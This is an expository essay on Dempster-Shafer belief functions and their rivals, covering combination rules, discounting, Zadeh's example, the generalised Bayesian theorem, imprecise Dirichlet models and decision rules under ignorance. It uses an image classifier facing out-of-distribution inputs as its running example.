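The conflict mass κ is the sum of the products of masses for pairs of sets with no elements in common. If κ = 1, the two sources contradict each other completely and the rule is undefined. The order of combination doesn't matter, and combining any mass function with the vacuous one leaves it unchanged.

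The rule multiplies the masses because it assumes the clues are independent. If two colleagues pass on the same drunk witness's story and we treat their reports as separate clues, the mass on {cat, dog} rises from 0.8 to 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96 without any new information. Smets thinks uncritical use of Dempster's rules explains most of the errors in the literature.

Learning something for certain is a special case. If we learn that the animal is not a dog, the witness's 0.8 on {cat, dog} moves to {cat}, and the 0.2 on Θ moves to {cat, horse}. The transferable belief model gets its name from these transfers.

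### Discounting an unreliable source

Suppose a source gives us a mass function but has a probability α of being unreliable. If the source is reliable, we accept its masses, and if it isn't, we should use the vacuous function. Discounting takes the weighted average of these two cases. It multiplies every mass by 1 − α and then adds α to the mass on Θ.

Denœux lists several reasons to discount a source, including a faulty sensor, poor measuring conditions, and information about an object that only partly resembles the one in question. The last is close to the problem of OOD inputs. Suppose a softmax classifier gives the thermal image of a cat probabilities of 0.90 for dog, 0.06 for cat and 0.04 for horse. If we discount this output with α = 0.8, the masses become 0.18, 0.012 and 0.008, with 0.8 on Θ. The belief in "cat" falls from 0.06 to 0.012, but its plausibility rises from 0.06 to 0.812.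 With α = 1, all the mass would be on Θ, so the belief function would be vacuous.

Discounting is a sensible way to handle the output once we know how far to trust it, but it doesn't detect that the image is strange. Something else has to supply α, and if α is 0 for the thermal image, the confident wrong answer doesn't change.

### Zadeh's example

Lotfi Zadeh posed the best-known problem for Dempster's rule in 1979, with an example of two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis. In an animal version, two experts look at the same photo. The first assigns 0.99 to "cat" and 0.01 to "horse", and the second assigns 0.99 to "dog" and 0.01 to "horse".

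Three of the pairs have nothing in common: cat and dog, with a product of 0.9801, and cat and horse and horse and dog, with 0.0099 each. Their products add up to a conflict mass of 0.9999. The only matching pair is horse and horse, with a product of 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the conflict mass and divides 0.0001 by 0.0001, so "horse" gets all the belief.

Other rules differ in what they do with the 0.9999. Ronald Yager's rule moves it to Θ. The transferable belief model leaves it on the empty set, because Smets drops the requirement that m(∅) = 0 and doesn't rescale the other masses. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade give each conflicting product to the union of the two sets, because at least one expert may be right.

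| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Dempster | {horse} 1 |
| Yager | Θ 0.9999, {horse} 0.0001 |
| Transferable belief model | ∅ 0.9999, {horse} 0.0001 |
| Dubois and Prade | {cat, dog} 0.9801, {cat, horse} 0.0099, {dog, horse} 0.0099, {horse} 0.0001 |

Dempster's answer follows from the inputs, absurd as it looks. The first expert rules out a dog and the second rules out a cat, so if both are completely reliable, only a horse is left. A Bayesian who treats the experts' numbers as independent evidence, multiplies them and rescales will get the same result. The remedy in Shafer's theory is to discount the experts. If each has a 10% chance of being unreliable, Dempster's rule gives about 0.47 to "cat", 0.47 to "dog", 0.01 to "horse" and 0.05 to Θ, which seems about right for two good experts who disagree. The example shows the danger of combining overconfident sources more than it refutes the rule,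 and softmax classifiers are often overconfident on OOD inputs.

Yager's rule avoids the absurd answer, but its result can depend on the order in which the sources are combined. Suppose three experts are certain of "cat", "dog" and "cat". If we combine the first two, all the mass goes to Θ, and adding the third then moves it to "cat". If we instead combine the two who agree and then add the dog expert, all the mass ends up on Θ. Yager's rule also represents strong disagreement in almost the same way as having no evidence. The transferable belief model avoids both problems.

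### "No idea which" and "perhaps none of these"

If m(Θ) = 1, the belief function is vacuous. It assigns full belief to the answer being one of the three animals, but none to any particular animal. This is a good description of what someone who can't read thermal images should believe about the thermal image of the cat, because the cat is one of the three animals but they can't tell which one is shown.

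The vacuous belief function, which puts all its mass on Θ, is wrong for the truck. It has Bel(Θ) = 1, so it expresses complete certainty that the truck is a cat, a dog or a horse.

Under what Smets calls the *open-world assumption*, the true answer may lie outside the frame, and mass on the empty set can express that possibility. Suppose one expert reports "cat", meaning "a cat, or something not on our list", and another reports "dog", meaning "a dog, or something not on our list". Both can be right only if the thing in the photo isn't on the list. Combining their conflicting reports puts mass on the empty set, and that mass then supports "none of these".

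But Smets also explains mass on the empty set as conflict between sources, which may mean only that one of them is wrong. Suppose the animal classifier combines one program that uses shapes with another that uses textures. On the thermal cat, the shapes may strongly support "cat" while the strange textures strongly support "dog". This puts a lot of mass on the empty set, although "cat" is on the list and correct. On the truck, both programs might find no match and put all their mass on Θ, or both might misclassify it as a horse. Neither case involves conflict, so the empty set gets no mass. Mass on the empty set can therefore mean "perhaps none of these", but it is an unreliable test for an unknown class.

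A more direct solution is to add "something else" to the frame. The vacuous function on this larger frame would cover the truck as well as the thermal cat, and mass on {something else} alone would be evidence that none of the three animals is correct. Unforeseen possibilities deserve attention because, as Denœux notes, many industrial disasters result from scenarios that nobody foresaw. However, a classifier trained only on cats, dogs and horses has no examples of "something else" to learn from.

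### What do the numbers mean?

The computer scientist Judea Pearl argued in 1990 that belief functions give the probability that the evidence *proves* a proposition, rather than the probability that the proposition is true or a measure of how strongly we should believe it. In the drunk witness example, the belief of 0.8 in "cat or dog" is the chance that the witness was sober, in which case the report proves that the animal was one or the other. If the witness was drunk, the animal might still be a cat or a dog.

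Defenders of the theory accept much of this description. Denœux defines belief as the probability that the evidence implies a proposition. Shafer had already proposed a similar interpretation, in which a source sends us a true message in a code that it picks at random, with known probabilities. We decode the message with every possible code, and the mass of a set is the total probability of the codes that produce that set. In this comparison, chance decides what the evidence means, whereas in a Bayesian model we compare our situation to one in which chance decides the truth, such as a lottery that picks the animal.

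Smets replied to Pearl's criticisms of belief functions in a 1992 paper, *Resolving misunderstandings about belief functions*. He treats the probability of provability and the transferable belief model as different models that use belief functions. In the transferable belief model, belief is the support that the evidence justifies. In his example, a witness with a reliability of 0.7 testifies that a killer is male. A Bayesian who starts from even odds gives "male" a probability of 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85, while Smets gives it a belief of 0.7. He argues that the extra 0.15 would be justified only if someone had picked the killer at random from a population that is half male.

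Pearl also objected to how belief functions change when new information arrives. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin out of our sight, and a helper can see both the coin and the unknown animal. We ask the helper whether the two "match", meaning heads with a cat or tails with some other animal. If the answer is yes, heads would prove that the animal is a cat, so the belief in "cat" rises from 0 to 1/2. If the answer is no, tails would prove it, so the belief again rises to 1/2. Either answer also raises the belief in "not a cat" from 0 to 1/2. We therefore know before asking that both beliefs will rise. For a Bayesian, neither answer changes the probability of a cat, whatever it was before, because the coin is fair.

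In 1992, Joseph Halpern and Ronald Fagin argued that people use belief functions in two different ways and run into problems when they confuse the two. In the first, a belief function is a generalised probability, with belief and plausibility as lower and upper bounds on the probability of a proposition. In the second, it represents evidence, which changes an existing opinion. Dempster's rule makes sense only in the second use, as a way to combine evidence.

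Suppose two independent sources each put 0.5 on "cat" and 0.5 on Θ. Dempster's rule combines them into a belief of 0.75 in "cat". This is right if the numbers represent evidence, because each source then has a 50% chance of proving that the animal is a cat, and there is only a 25% chance that both fail. If the numbers are instead lower bounds on probability, 0.75 is too high, because a probability of exactly 0.5 would satisfy both bounds.

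Shafer denied that his degrees of belief are bounds on an unknown true probability, and Denœux agrees. We can always list the probability distributions that fit between belief and plausibility (the credal set), but Denœux regards this as a purely formal exercise. Cuzzolin calls the reading of belief functions as credal sets "rather controversial". Smets goes further and calls his model a theory in its own right, not an adaptation of probability. He uses probabilities only for betting, and derives them from the belief function. These replies answer the complaint about bounds, but the coin example remains a problem.

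Halpern and Fagin's distinction helps with the coin. After the helper's answer, the mass is 1/2 on {cat} and 1/2 on {dog, horse}. Combining this with any prior over the three animals by Dempster's rule returns the same prior, so the mass function correctly represents the helper's answer as worthless evidence. The masses are misleading only if we read them as opinions about the animal. The same applies to the ignorance mass, which has dropped from 1 to 0 although nobody has learned anything that would change a prior. A low ignorance mass therefore doesn't guarantee that the evidence is informative, even when every step of the calculation is correct.

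## Can anything be learned from a state of total ignorance?

A learner needs a state of ignorance that evidence can change. Norton proposes assigning the same degree of belief to every uncertain statement, but Bayesian updating leaves this assignment unchanged. Evidence can change the vacuous belief function, at least under Dempster's rule.

If we start with all the mass on Θ and then hear the short-sighted witness, we adopt the witness's masses, 0.8 on {cat, dog} and 0.2 on Θ, because intersecting a set with Θ doesn't change it.

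In Bayes' theorem, a flat likelihood has the same neutral effect. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data we observed. If all three animals have the same likelihood, multiplying the prior by it and rescaling leaves the prior unchanged. A flat *prior* is not neutral. Combining 1/3 for each animal with the witness's report gives 0.45 for cat, 0.45 for dog and 0.09 for horse, with nothing left on {cat, dog} or on Θ. Intersecting a single animal with any set gives either that animal or the empty set, so once all the mass is on single animals, no later evidence can move it back to a larger set.

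### Bayes' theorem without a prior

The witness supplied a ready-made mass function over animals, but a classifier has to turn the features of a photo into beliefs about the animal. Smets proposed the *generalised Bayesian theorem* for this. He first defined it in his 1978 thesis on medical diagnosis and developed it in a journal article, *The Disjunctive Rule of Combination and the Generalized Bayesian Theorem* (Smets, 1993).

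Suppose the photo was taken indoors, and that this is true of 80% of cat photos, 40% of dog photos and 10% of horse photos. Bayes' theorem with a uniform prior rescales these likelihoods to add up to 1, which gives 0.62, 0.31 and 0.08. The generalised theorem uses the same three likelihoods and no prior. In Smets's formula, the plausibility of a set A is

Pl(A) = 1 − Π (1 − L(θ)), multiplied over all classes θ in A,

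where L(θ) is the likelihood of class θ. It follows that the mass of A is the product of L(θ) for every class in A and 1 − L(θ) for every class outside it.

We can get the same masses by treating "indoors" as three separate clues, one against each animal. The clue against "cat" puts 0.2 on {dog, horse} and 0.8 on Θ, since indoor photos are common for cats. The clue against "horse" is much stronger and puts 0.9 on {cat, dog}. Combining all three by Dempster's rule, without the final rescaling, gives:

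| Set | Calculation | Mass |
|---|---|---|
| {cat} | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.432 |
| {dog} | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.072 |
| {horse} | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.012 |
| {cat, dog} | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.288 |
| {cat, horse} | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.048 |
| {dog, horse} | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.008 |
| Θ | 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.032 |
| ∅ | 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.108 |

"Cat" has a belief of 0.432 and a plausibility of 0.8, equal to its likelihood. The mass of 0.288 on {cat, dog} supports "not a horse" without favouring cat or dog, and it has no equivalent in the Bayesian answer.

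If we have a prior, we can add it afterwards by Dempster's rule, which multiplies each animal's prior probability by its plausibility. Rescaling then gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem. For example, a prior of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 becomes 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 by either method. Smets considers the freedom to leave the prior out a major advantage in diagnosis, where critics of Bayesian methods often ask how the prior was chosen. *Target identification based on the transferable belief model interpretation of Dempster-Shafer model* (Delmotte and Smets, 2004) uses the generalized Bayesian theorem to identify targets from the readings of several sensors.

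The theorem still needs the likelihoods, which in a classifier come from training data. So although it doesn't assume how common each animal is, it still assumes that indoor photos make up the same share of each animal's photos as they did in training.

### An input that is unlikely under every class

Now suppose the photo has a colour pattern that occurs in only 1% of the training photos of each animal. The theorem assigns 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.97, to the empty set. Each single animal gets 0.0098, each pair gets 0.0001, and Θ gets one millionth.

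If we rescale to remove the empty set, each animal gets a belief of 0.33 and the ignorance mass on Θ is only 0.00003, which is almost exactly the uniform Bayesian answer. So a vacuous prior doesn't by itself lead to a vacuous result for an outlier. Under the theorem, the result is vacuous only for a feature that is certain under every class, such as "the photo shows an animal".

Smets would not rescale, but the 0.97 this leaves on the empty set is an unreliable alarm because it depends on how much detail we record. Suppose we add the last digit of the indoor photo's file number to its description. The digit is random and has nothing to do with the animal, so all three likelihoods fall by a factor of ten, to 0.08, 0.04 and 0.01. The Bayesian answer doesn't change, but the mass on the empty set rises from 0.108 to 0.874, even though the photo is no stranger than before.

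A complete image is so detailed that any particular arrangement of pixels has a tiny probability under every class. If we applied the theorem directly to those probabilities, nearly all the mass would go to the empty set, even for an ordinary photo of a cat. To use the empty set to flag unfamiliar inputs, a developer has to choose features coarse enough to be common in familiar photos, and that choice determines which inputs are flagged.

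In *Likelihood-based belief function*, Denœux defends a rival rule that avoids this dependence on detail. It divides every likelihood by the largest one, so that only their ratios matter. For the indoor photo, the plausibilities of cat, dog and horse become 1, 0.5 and 0.125. The rule then assigns mass only to nested sets, here 0.5 to {cat}, 0.375 to {cat, dog} and 0.125 to Θ. For the strange colours, all three plausibilities are 1 and all the mass goes to Θ, which is the vacuous result we were looking for.

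This result depends on how the likelihoods compare across the animals, though, not on how strange the photo is. A feature found in 90% of the photos of each animal would give the same result. If a thermal image has a likelihood of one in a billion for "dog" and one in a trillion for both "cat" and "horse", Denœux's rule gives "dog" a belief of 0.999. The generalised Bayesian theorem gives about the same belief after rescaling, so both rules can be as confident about an OOD input as softmax is.

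Another problem with Denœux's rule is that its answer depends on whether we combine evidence before or after applying it. Suppose an independent second feature of the indoor photo has likelihoods of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.1, and so favours "dog" as much as "indoors" favours "cat". If we multiply the likelihoods first and then apply the rule, {cat, dog} gets 0.97 and neither animal gets any belief of its own. If we apply the rule to each feature and then combine the results by Dempster's rule, "cat" and "dog" each get a belief of 1/3. Halpern and Fagin used this kind of mismatch as an argument against belief functions. *Belief functions induced by random fuzzy sets* (2020) discusses it and resolves it by assigning mass to fuzzy sets, whose members can belong to a greater or lesser degree. Smets's theorem gives the same answer in either order, as long as the features are independent within each class.

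### Updating every possible prior

A Bayesian who doesn't want to choose a prior can keep a set of them, as Benétreau-Dupin suggested in reply to Norton, and update each one. The most cautious choice is the set of *all* priors. The probability of "cat" then ranges from 0, which is its belief under the vacuous belief function, to 1, which is its plausibility.

The two representations no longer match once evidence arrives. The set of priors includes one that gives probability 1 to "horse", and an indoor photo does not change that, because horse photos are sometimes taken indoors. The set also includes a prior that gives probability 1 to "cat", so the probability of "cat" still ranges from 0 to 1 after the update. Under the generalised Bayesian theorem, by contrast, the belief and plausibility of "cat" become 0.48 and 0.90 after rescaling.

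The 0.48 is therefore not a lower bound that holds for every prior. Someone who starts with 0.98 on "horse" and 0.01 on each of the others ends up with only 0.07 for "cat". Smets never meant his numbers as bounds, but the comparison shows that the theorem yields an informative result from a vacuous start because it uses Dempster's rule. Someone who thinks we should update every prior instead has no reason to accept the 0.48.

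The same thing happens if we try to learn about the source of the boxes. The set of all priors includes some that assign probability 1 to the source producing cats one time in a thousand, and no run of cats will change that probability. The statistician Peter Walley showed that, very generally, a vacuous set of priors stays vacuous whatever data we collect. *Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2007) explains that this is awkward because Walley had also proved that the vacuous model is the only coherent one that treats all the answers alike and gives an event the same probability however finely we divide the alternatives. A learner who wants both properties in beliefs about the next animal, and assumes nothing about the source, therefore cannot learn.

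### The imprecise Dirichlet model

Walley avoided this problem by keeping the vacuous bounds for the next animal but restricting the priors over sources. His *imprecise Dirichlet model* uses every Dirichlet distribution whose parameters add up to a fixed number, s. With s = 2, the set includes Dir(⅔,⅔,⅔), Dir(1.98, 0.01, 0.01) and Dir(0.01, 0.01, 1.98). Before we see any data, the probability of a cat can be as close to 0 or 1 as we like.

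After N animals, of which n were cats, the bounds on the probability that the next one is a cat are

n/(N + s) and (n + s)/(N + s).

With s = 2, seeing three cats in three trials moves the bounds on the probability of a cat from 0 and 1 to 0.6 and 1. The bounds for a dog become 0 and 0.4. After 100 animals, the gap between the bounds narrows to 0.02. Splitting "dog" into three breeds leaves the bounds for "cat" unchanged, but changes the prediction from a flat Dirichlet prior.

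The model learns because each prior in the set counts for only as much as s observations, so enough data will outweigh all of them. We have to choose s, and the choice matters when data are scarce. After three cats, the lower bound is 0.75 with s = 1 and 0.23 with s = 10.

When we fix s, we also assume something about the source before we have seen any animals. A source that produces cats and dogs equally often gives "a cat, then a dog" a probability of 1/4. If we were completely ignorant about the source, we should allow for that probability, but with s = 2 the upper bound is only 1/6. Under every prior in the set, seeing one animal raises the probability that the next will be the same. Piatti and colleagues describe this as complete ignorance about the outcomes but not about the chances that produce them, and follow Walley in calling it *near-ignorance*.

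### When the labels contain errors

The imprecise Dirichlet model assumes that we identify each animal correctly. Piatti and colleagues proved that without this assumption, starting from near-ignorance is often no better than starting from total ignorance.

Suppose we never look into the boxes ourselves and rely on an assistant who mistakes 1% of dogs and horses for cats. The assistant reports ten cats in a row. A source with no cats has a probability of 1 in 10²⁰ of producing these reports. But the set contains priors so concentrated on sources with almost no cats that those sources remain the most probable after the reports, so the lower bound on the probability of a cat on the next trial stays at 0. A thousand reports wouldn't raise it, and neither would a better assistant, unless the error rate were exactly zero. In that case, a source with no cats could not have produced the reports,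 and even the prior least favourable to cats would have to shift towards them.

Piatti and colleagues illustrate the result with a medical test. If the test can give both false positives and false negatives, no number of test results will narrow the vacuous bounds on the probability that the next patient is ill, even if we know both error rates exactly. The same applies to continuous measurements with bell-shaped errors, because any class could then produce any measurement.

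This is a serious problem for the claim that a set of priors can start from ignorance and learn from real data, because real training labels contain mistakes. It is less of a problem for Bayesian learning in general, since someone who starts from the single prior Dir(1,1,1) and allows for the 1% error rate will become confident of seeing more cats. The bounds fail to move only because the most extreme prior in the set always determines them. If, for example, we require every Dirichlet parameter to be at least 0.1, the lower bound will rise as the reports come in, but the bounds will no longer start at 0 and 1. Piatti and colleagues recommend looking for weak beliefs of this kind, which are close to near-ignorance but somewhat stronger.

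### Guaranteed error rates

Liu and Martin ask how often a method will mislead its users. They like belief functions because these can express ignorance, but complain that the numbers in Dempster-Shafer theory have no common scale, so a belief of 0.9 might be large in one application and small in another. Their *inferential models* produce belief functions which guarantee that a false claim has at most an α chance of receiving a belief of 1 − α or more. For example, false claims should reach a belief of 0.95 no more than 5% of the time.

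Suppose we put the unknown animal on a scale whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 kg, and the scale reads 5 kg. The method has three steps:

1. Write the reading as the true weight plus an error, so the true weight is 5 minus the error.
2. Predict the unknown error with a random interval. One valid choice is to draw a number U from the same bell curve and use the interval from −|U| to |U|.
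3. Turn each interval for the error into an interval for the weight, here from 5 − |U| to 5 + |U|. The belief in a claim is the probability that this interval lies entirely inside the claim.

The belief that the animal weighs more than 3 kg is the probability that |U| is less than 2, which is 0.954. Its plausibility is 1. A Bayesian with a flat prior over weights would give the claim a probability of 0.977.

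The gap looks small here, but it can be much larger for other claims, such as the claim that the animal's weight differs from 3 kg by more than 10 grams. With the flat prior, the posterior probability of this claim is at least 0.992 whatever the scale reads, because a 20-gram window is so narrow compared with the scale's errors. If the animal weighs exactly 3 kg, the claim is false, yet the Bayesian is more than 99% confident in it every time. Under the inferential model, the false claim gets a belief of 0.95 or more in only about 5% of weighings. *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, II. General framework* (Martin, 2023) cites a 2019 proof that no method whose output is an ordinary probability distribution can provide this guarantee for every claim.

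A Bayesian can answer that someone who really holds the prior already considers a weight of almost exactly 3 kg very unlikely, and that posterior probabilities are accurate on average over the prior. Both sides are right about the mathematics, but they disagree about whether a method should be reliable for every possible truth or only on average over the truths its user expects. Requiring reliability for every possible truth seems more natural for someone who claims to have no expectations.

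Few people are in that position. Martin regards total ignorance as an extreme case and thinks almost every real problem comes with some prior information, but too little to justify a complete prior. An expert might be 90% sure that the weight lies in a certain range and have no opinion beyond that. His 2023 framework can use such partial priors and still control error rates.

### What each method has to assume

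A method can learn from a vacuous start, but only if it makes assumptions elsewhere. Smets's theorem takes the likelihoods as given and relies on Dempster's rule to combine them. Walley's model limits the strength of every prior through the parameter s and assumes the labels are correct. Liu and Martin's method requires a correct model of how the data are generated, including the distribution of errors.

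All of these assumptions are reasonable for new photos like those in the training set, but they are in doubt for the thermal cat. We can learn little from ordinary photos about how often a thermal image of a cat would have a given feature, so likelihoods estimated from them may be badly wrong, and an error guarantee based on the wrong model no longer holds. None of the methods checks whether its assumptions hold, so their outputs for the thermal cat need discounting, just as a softmax output does.

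## Does the difference matter when the model has to act?

A classifier with all its belief on {cat, dog, horse} may still have to name one animal. The usual rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities, but the vacuous belief function doesn't supply those probabilities. Smets and Kennes (1994), in *The transferable belief model*, therefore separate two levels. At the *credal* level, people represent their beliefs with a belief function. At the *pignistic* level, named after the Latin word for a wager, they convert those beliefs into probabilities to make a decision.

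### From belief to bets

We get the *pignistic probability* of an answer by sharing the mass of each set equally among its members:

BetP(θ) = 1/(1 − m(∅)) × Σ m(A)/|A|, summed over all sets A that contain θ.

Here |A| is the number of answers in A, and dividing by 1 − m(∅) makes the probabilities add up to 1 when the empty set has some mass. The vacuous belief function assigns a mass of 1 to the set of three animals, so each animal gets a probability of 1/3. For a forced bet on the unknown animal, the transferable belief model therefore gives the same probabilities as a uniform Bayesian prior.

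With partial evidence, the two methods no longer give the same probability. After the short-sighted witness's report, which puts 0.8 on {cat, dog} and 0.2 on Θ, "cat" has a pignistic probability of 0.4 + 0.067, or 0.467. Combining the same report with a uniform prior gives 0.455.

Smets accepts the standard argument that someone whose choices are coherent must act on some probability distribution, but he denies that this distribution has to describe what the person believes. Bets don't necessarily reveal beliefs, because two people with different beliefs can bet the same way, as they would on the fair draw and the unknown animal.

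Smets defends the equal split with an example. A coin toss decides which of two friends will visit you tonight, and you can buy only coke, wine or beer. You know that one friend wants wine and know nothing about the other's taste. You could work out the probabilities for each friend and average them, which gives wine (1 + 1/3)/2, or 2/3. You could also average your beliefs first, which puts 0.5 on {wine} and 0.5 on all three drinks, and then convert them to probabilities by sharing the mass equally. This also gives wine 2/3. Smets shows that the pignistic formula is the only one for which the two methods always agree, provided that impossible answers get probability 0 and that the names of the answers make no difference. In a 2005 article, he argues that anyone who accepts expected utility theory must also accept that the two methods should agree.

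A rival formula rescales the plausibilities of the single answers so that they add up to 1. It fails the drinks test because the second route gives wine only 1/2. So unlike the pignistic formula, it isn't consistent when we average beliefs. But it is always consistent when we combine evidence with Dempster's rule, which the pignistic formula is not. For example, it turns the witness's report into 0.455 for "cat", just as Bayes' theorem does with a uniform prior.

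Converting beliefs into bets can also remove a warning that the sources conflict. In the animal version of Zadeh's example, the transferable belief model put 0.9999 of the mass on the empty set and 0.0001 on {horse}. The pignistic formula divides the mass on {horse} by the total mass outside the empty set, which is also 0.0001, so the betting probability of a horse is 1. A developer who wants to act on the conflict has to check the mass on the empty set before the conversion.

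### The guard at the power plant

Smets and Kennes use the example of a power plant guard to argue for separating belief from betting. Two alarms that the guard has never heard of go off. According to the manual, the first means that circuit C is in state C1 or C2, and the second means that circuit D is in state D1, D2 or D3. The guard knows nothing else about either circuit, so he has a vacuous belief function for each. His pignistic probabilities are 1/2 for C1 and 1/3 for D1.

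On the next page, the guard reads that C is in state C1 exactly when D is in state D1, so the two statements are now equivalent. In Smets's account, his belief in each remains 0, so he believes equivalent statements equally. His odds also remain 1/2 for C1 and 1/3 for D1. Smets explains this gap by the *betting frame*, the list of answers on which someone can place separate stakes, which has two answers for C and three for D.

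A Bayesian can't give equivalent statements different probabilities. Smets asks which number the Bayesian guard should give up, and why, when he has no idea what the circuits are. The guard can get a definite answer by treating the link as evidence. Suppose he considered the circuits independent before he turned the page, so that each of the six combinations of states had probability 1/6. The link rules out three of them and leaves C1 with D1, C2 with D2, and C2 with D3, each now with probability 1/3. The probability of C1 falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and that of D1 stays at 1/3. This answer depends on assuming independence and on the original 1/2 and 1/3, which came from counting states and so are open to the refinement argument against uniform priors.

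### Odds that guarantee a loss

A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that each look fair to the person who accepts them but together lose that person money whatever happens. Odds that obey the rules of probability prevent this if the person places all the bets at once and on a single frame (one list of possible answers). Pignistic probabilities obey these rules within any single frame. Smets went further in his 1993 paper "No Dutch Book can be built against the TBM...", claiming that this holds even though the model doesn't update by Bayes' rule.

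Paul Snow argued the opposite in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1998. Zhou and Feng, in *Extend Transferable Belief Models with Probabilistic Priors*, accept his result and attribute it to the partial separation of betting from belief. The guard's odds show how that separation can cost money. He will pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if C is in state C1, at odds of 1/2, and sell for 33 cents a ticket that pays $1 if D is in state D1, at odds of 1/3. Either both tickets pay or neither does, so he loses 17 cents either way.

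Smets's definition of a betting frame suggests a defence. If the guard can bet on both circuits, he can place separate stakes on three joint states, so he should use odds of 1/3 for C1 as well as for D1. This works if he sees both offers at the start, but not if he has already bought the first ticket at 50 cents when the second offer arrives.

A sure loss is also possible with a single frame if the bets come at different times. Suppose a classifier puts a mass of 1/2 on {cat} and 1/2 on {dog, horse}, so its odds are 1/2 for a cat and 1/4 each for a dog and a horse. A bookmaker, who will soon find out whether the animal is a horse, proposes three trades:

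1. The classifier pays $16 for a ticket that pays $24 for a cat and refunds the $16 for a horse.
2. It pays $3 for a ticket that pays $4 if the animal is not a horse.
3. If the animal turns out not to be a horse, it sells a ticket that pays $24 for a cat.

The first two prices are fair at the classifier's odds. If the animal is not a horse, the mass on {dog, horse} moves to {dog}, and the odds become 1/2 for a cat and 1/2 for a dog, so the fair price of the third ticket is $12. The classifier loses $3 whether the animal is a cat, a dog or a horse. Bayes' rule would have raised the probability of a cat to 2/3 and the price of the third ticket to $16, which would have removed the sure loss.

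*Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits Ian Hacking with pointing out in 1967 that a person who revises their odds in some way other than by Bayes' rule isn't automatically open to a sure loss. The bookmaker has to know in advance how the odds will change, so the argument works only against someone who fixed an updating rule beforehand. It therefore applies to a program that always uses Dempster's rule, though not to people who decide how to update as they go along.

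Smets's own list of publications, updated in March 2005, includes no paper on decisions whose title refers to Snow's argument. Zhou and Feng propose a repair. They keep one mass function to represent the evidence and build a second for decisions by multiplying each set's mass by its prior probability and rescaling. The odds then no longer depend on the choice of frame. But when the evidence is vacuous, as it is for the guard, the odds can only come from the prior, so accepting the repair means giving up the idea that someone without a prior can bet.

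This weakness is easy to overstate. An image classifier does not take bets, although a system that makes many linked decisions could in principle choose a sequence that is worse than another in every case. Protection from a Dutch book also does not mean that a model is right. Catonini and Lanzani (2022) prove that an agent who receives a new bet after every discovery can avoid a sure loss if and only if each belief follows from the previous one by Bayes' rule, even when the agent's model is misspecified. A Bayesian classifier can therefore be coherent and still be confident that a thermal image of a cat shows a dog.

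### Answer or abstain

Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0, and abstaining has a loss of 0.3. A classifier that uses probabilities should answer only if the most probable animal has a probability above 0.7. For both the fair draw and the unknown animal, every answer has an expected loss of 2/3, so the classifier abstains. A Bayesian with a second-order prior such as Dir(1,1,1) also abstains, because the expected loss depends only on the average probability of each animal.

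Some decision rules skip the pignistic step and use the belief function directly. For each set with mass, the *worst-case* rule takes the loss that would result if the answer were the set's most harmful member, and multiplies it by the mass. The *best-case* rule uses the most favourable member instead. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a fixed weighted average of the two. A more cautious rule discards an option only if no probability distribution between belief and plausibility makes it the best.

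| Rule | Cost of naming a cat, fair draw | Cost of naming a cat, unknown animal | Choice for the unknown animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pignistic | 2/3 | 2/3 | Abstain |
| Worst case | 2/3 | 1 | Abstain |
| Best case | 2/3 | 0 | Name an animal |
| Hurwicz, equal weights | 2/3 | 1/2 | Abstain |
| Keep every option that could be best | 2/3 | From 0 to 1 | No choice among the four options |

All five rules abstain for the fair draw. For the unknown animal, the Hurwicz rule would name an animal if its weight on the worst case were below 0.3. The program would then take a risk because the odds are unknown, when the known odds of the fair draw would have ruled it out. The last rule keeps "cat", "dog", "horse" and "abstain", since each is best under some distribution. This accurately reflects the evidence, but the developer still has to choose what the program does, and abstaining would be the obvious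 default.

If abstaining costs 0.8 instead, a classifier using the pignistic rule answers in both cases. Under the worst-case rule, it answers for the fair draw, where the expected cost is 2/3, but abstains for the unknown animal. Even this difference disappears if the classifier may choose its answer at random with equal chances, because it will then be wrong with probability 2/3 whichever animal is in the box.

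Rules like Hurwicz's are worth considering because they don't depend on how finely we divide the answers. *Dynamic consistency and decision making under vacuous belief* (Giang, 2012) describes a result from the early 1950s by Hurwicz and Kenneth Arrow. They required that a choice under complete ignorance stay the same when we rename the possibilities or merge those that lead to the same outcome under every option. With two further conditions, this means that only an option's best and worst outcomes can matter. The pignistic rule violates the merging requirement, since splitting "dog" into breeds lowers the probability it assigns to "cat".

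A drawback of rules like Hurwicz's is that they ignore everything between the worst and best outcomes. A ticket that pays $1 for a cat and a ticket that pays $1 for a cat or a dog both have a worst outcome of $0 and a best outcome of $1. Hurwicz's rule values them equally, although the second pays whenever the first does and also pays for a dog.

### Plans with several steps

A program that plans ahead usually works backwards. It values the last choice first, puts that value in place of the choice, and repeats until it reaches the present. This gives the right result only if valuing a plan in stages gives the same number as valuing it all at once. Expected utility with Bayesian updating has this property, which Giang calls *sequential consistency*, but ignorance makes it much harder to achieve.

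A ticket that pays $1 if the unknown animal is a cat is worth 50 cents under Hurwicz's rule with equal weights. Suppose that someone will first announce whether the animal is a horse. If it is a horse, the ticket will be worthless. Otherwise it will be worth 50 cents, because we will still be completely ignorant about whether the animal is a cat or a dog. Applying the same rule to these two values makes the ticket worth 25 cents before the announcement. We would therefore refuse a certain 40 cents for the ticket if no announcement were coming but accept it if one were, even though the announcement doesn't change what the ticket pays.

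Giang works out which rules avoid this problem, assuming that an option's value depends only on its best and worst outcomes, changes continuously with them, and never falls when they improve. Each such rule has a fixed number *a*. If every outcome is at least *a*, the option is worth its worst outcome. If every outcome is at most *a*, the option is worth its best outcome. Otherwise, it is worth *a*. When outcomes range from 0 to 1, setting *a* to 0 gives the worst-case rule and setting it to 1 gives the best-case rule, but no weighted average that gives some weight to both avoids the problem.

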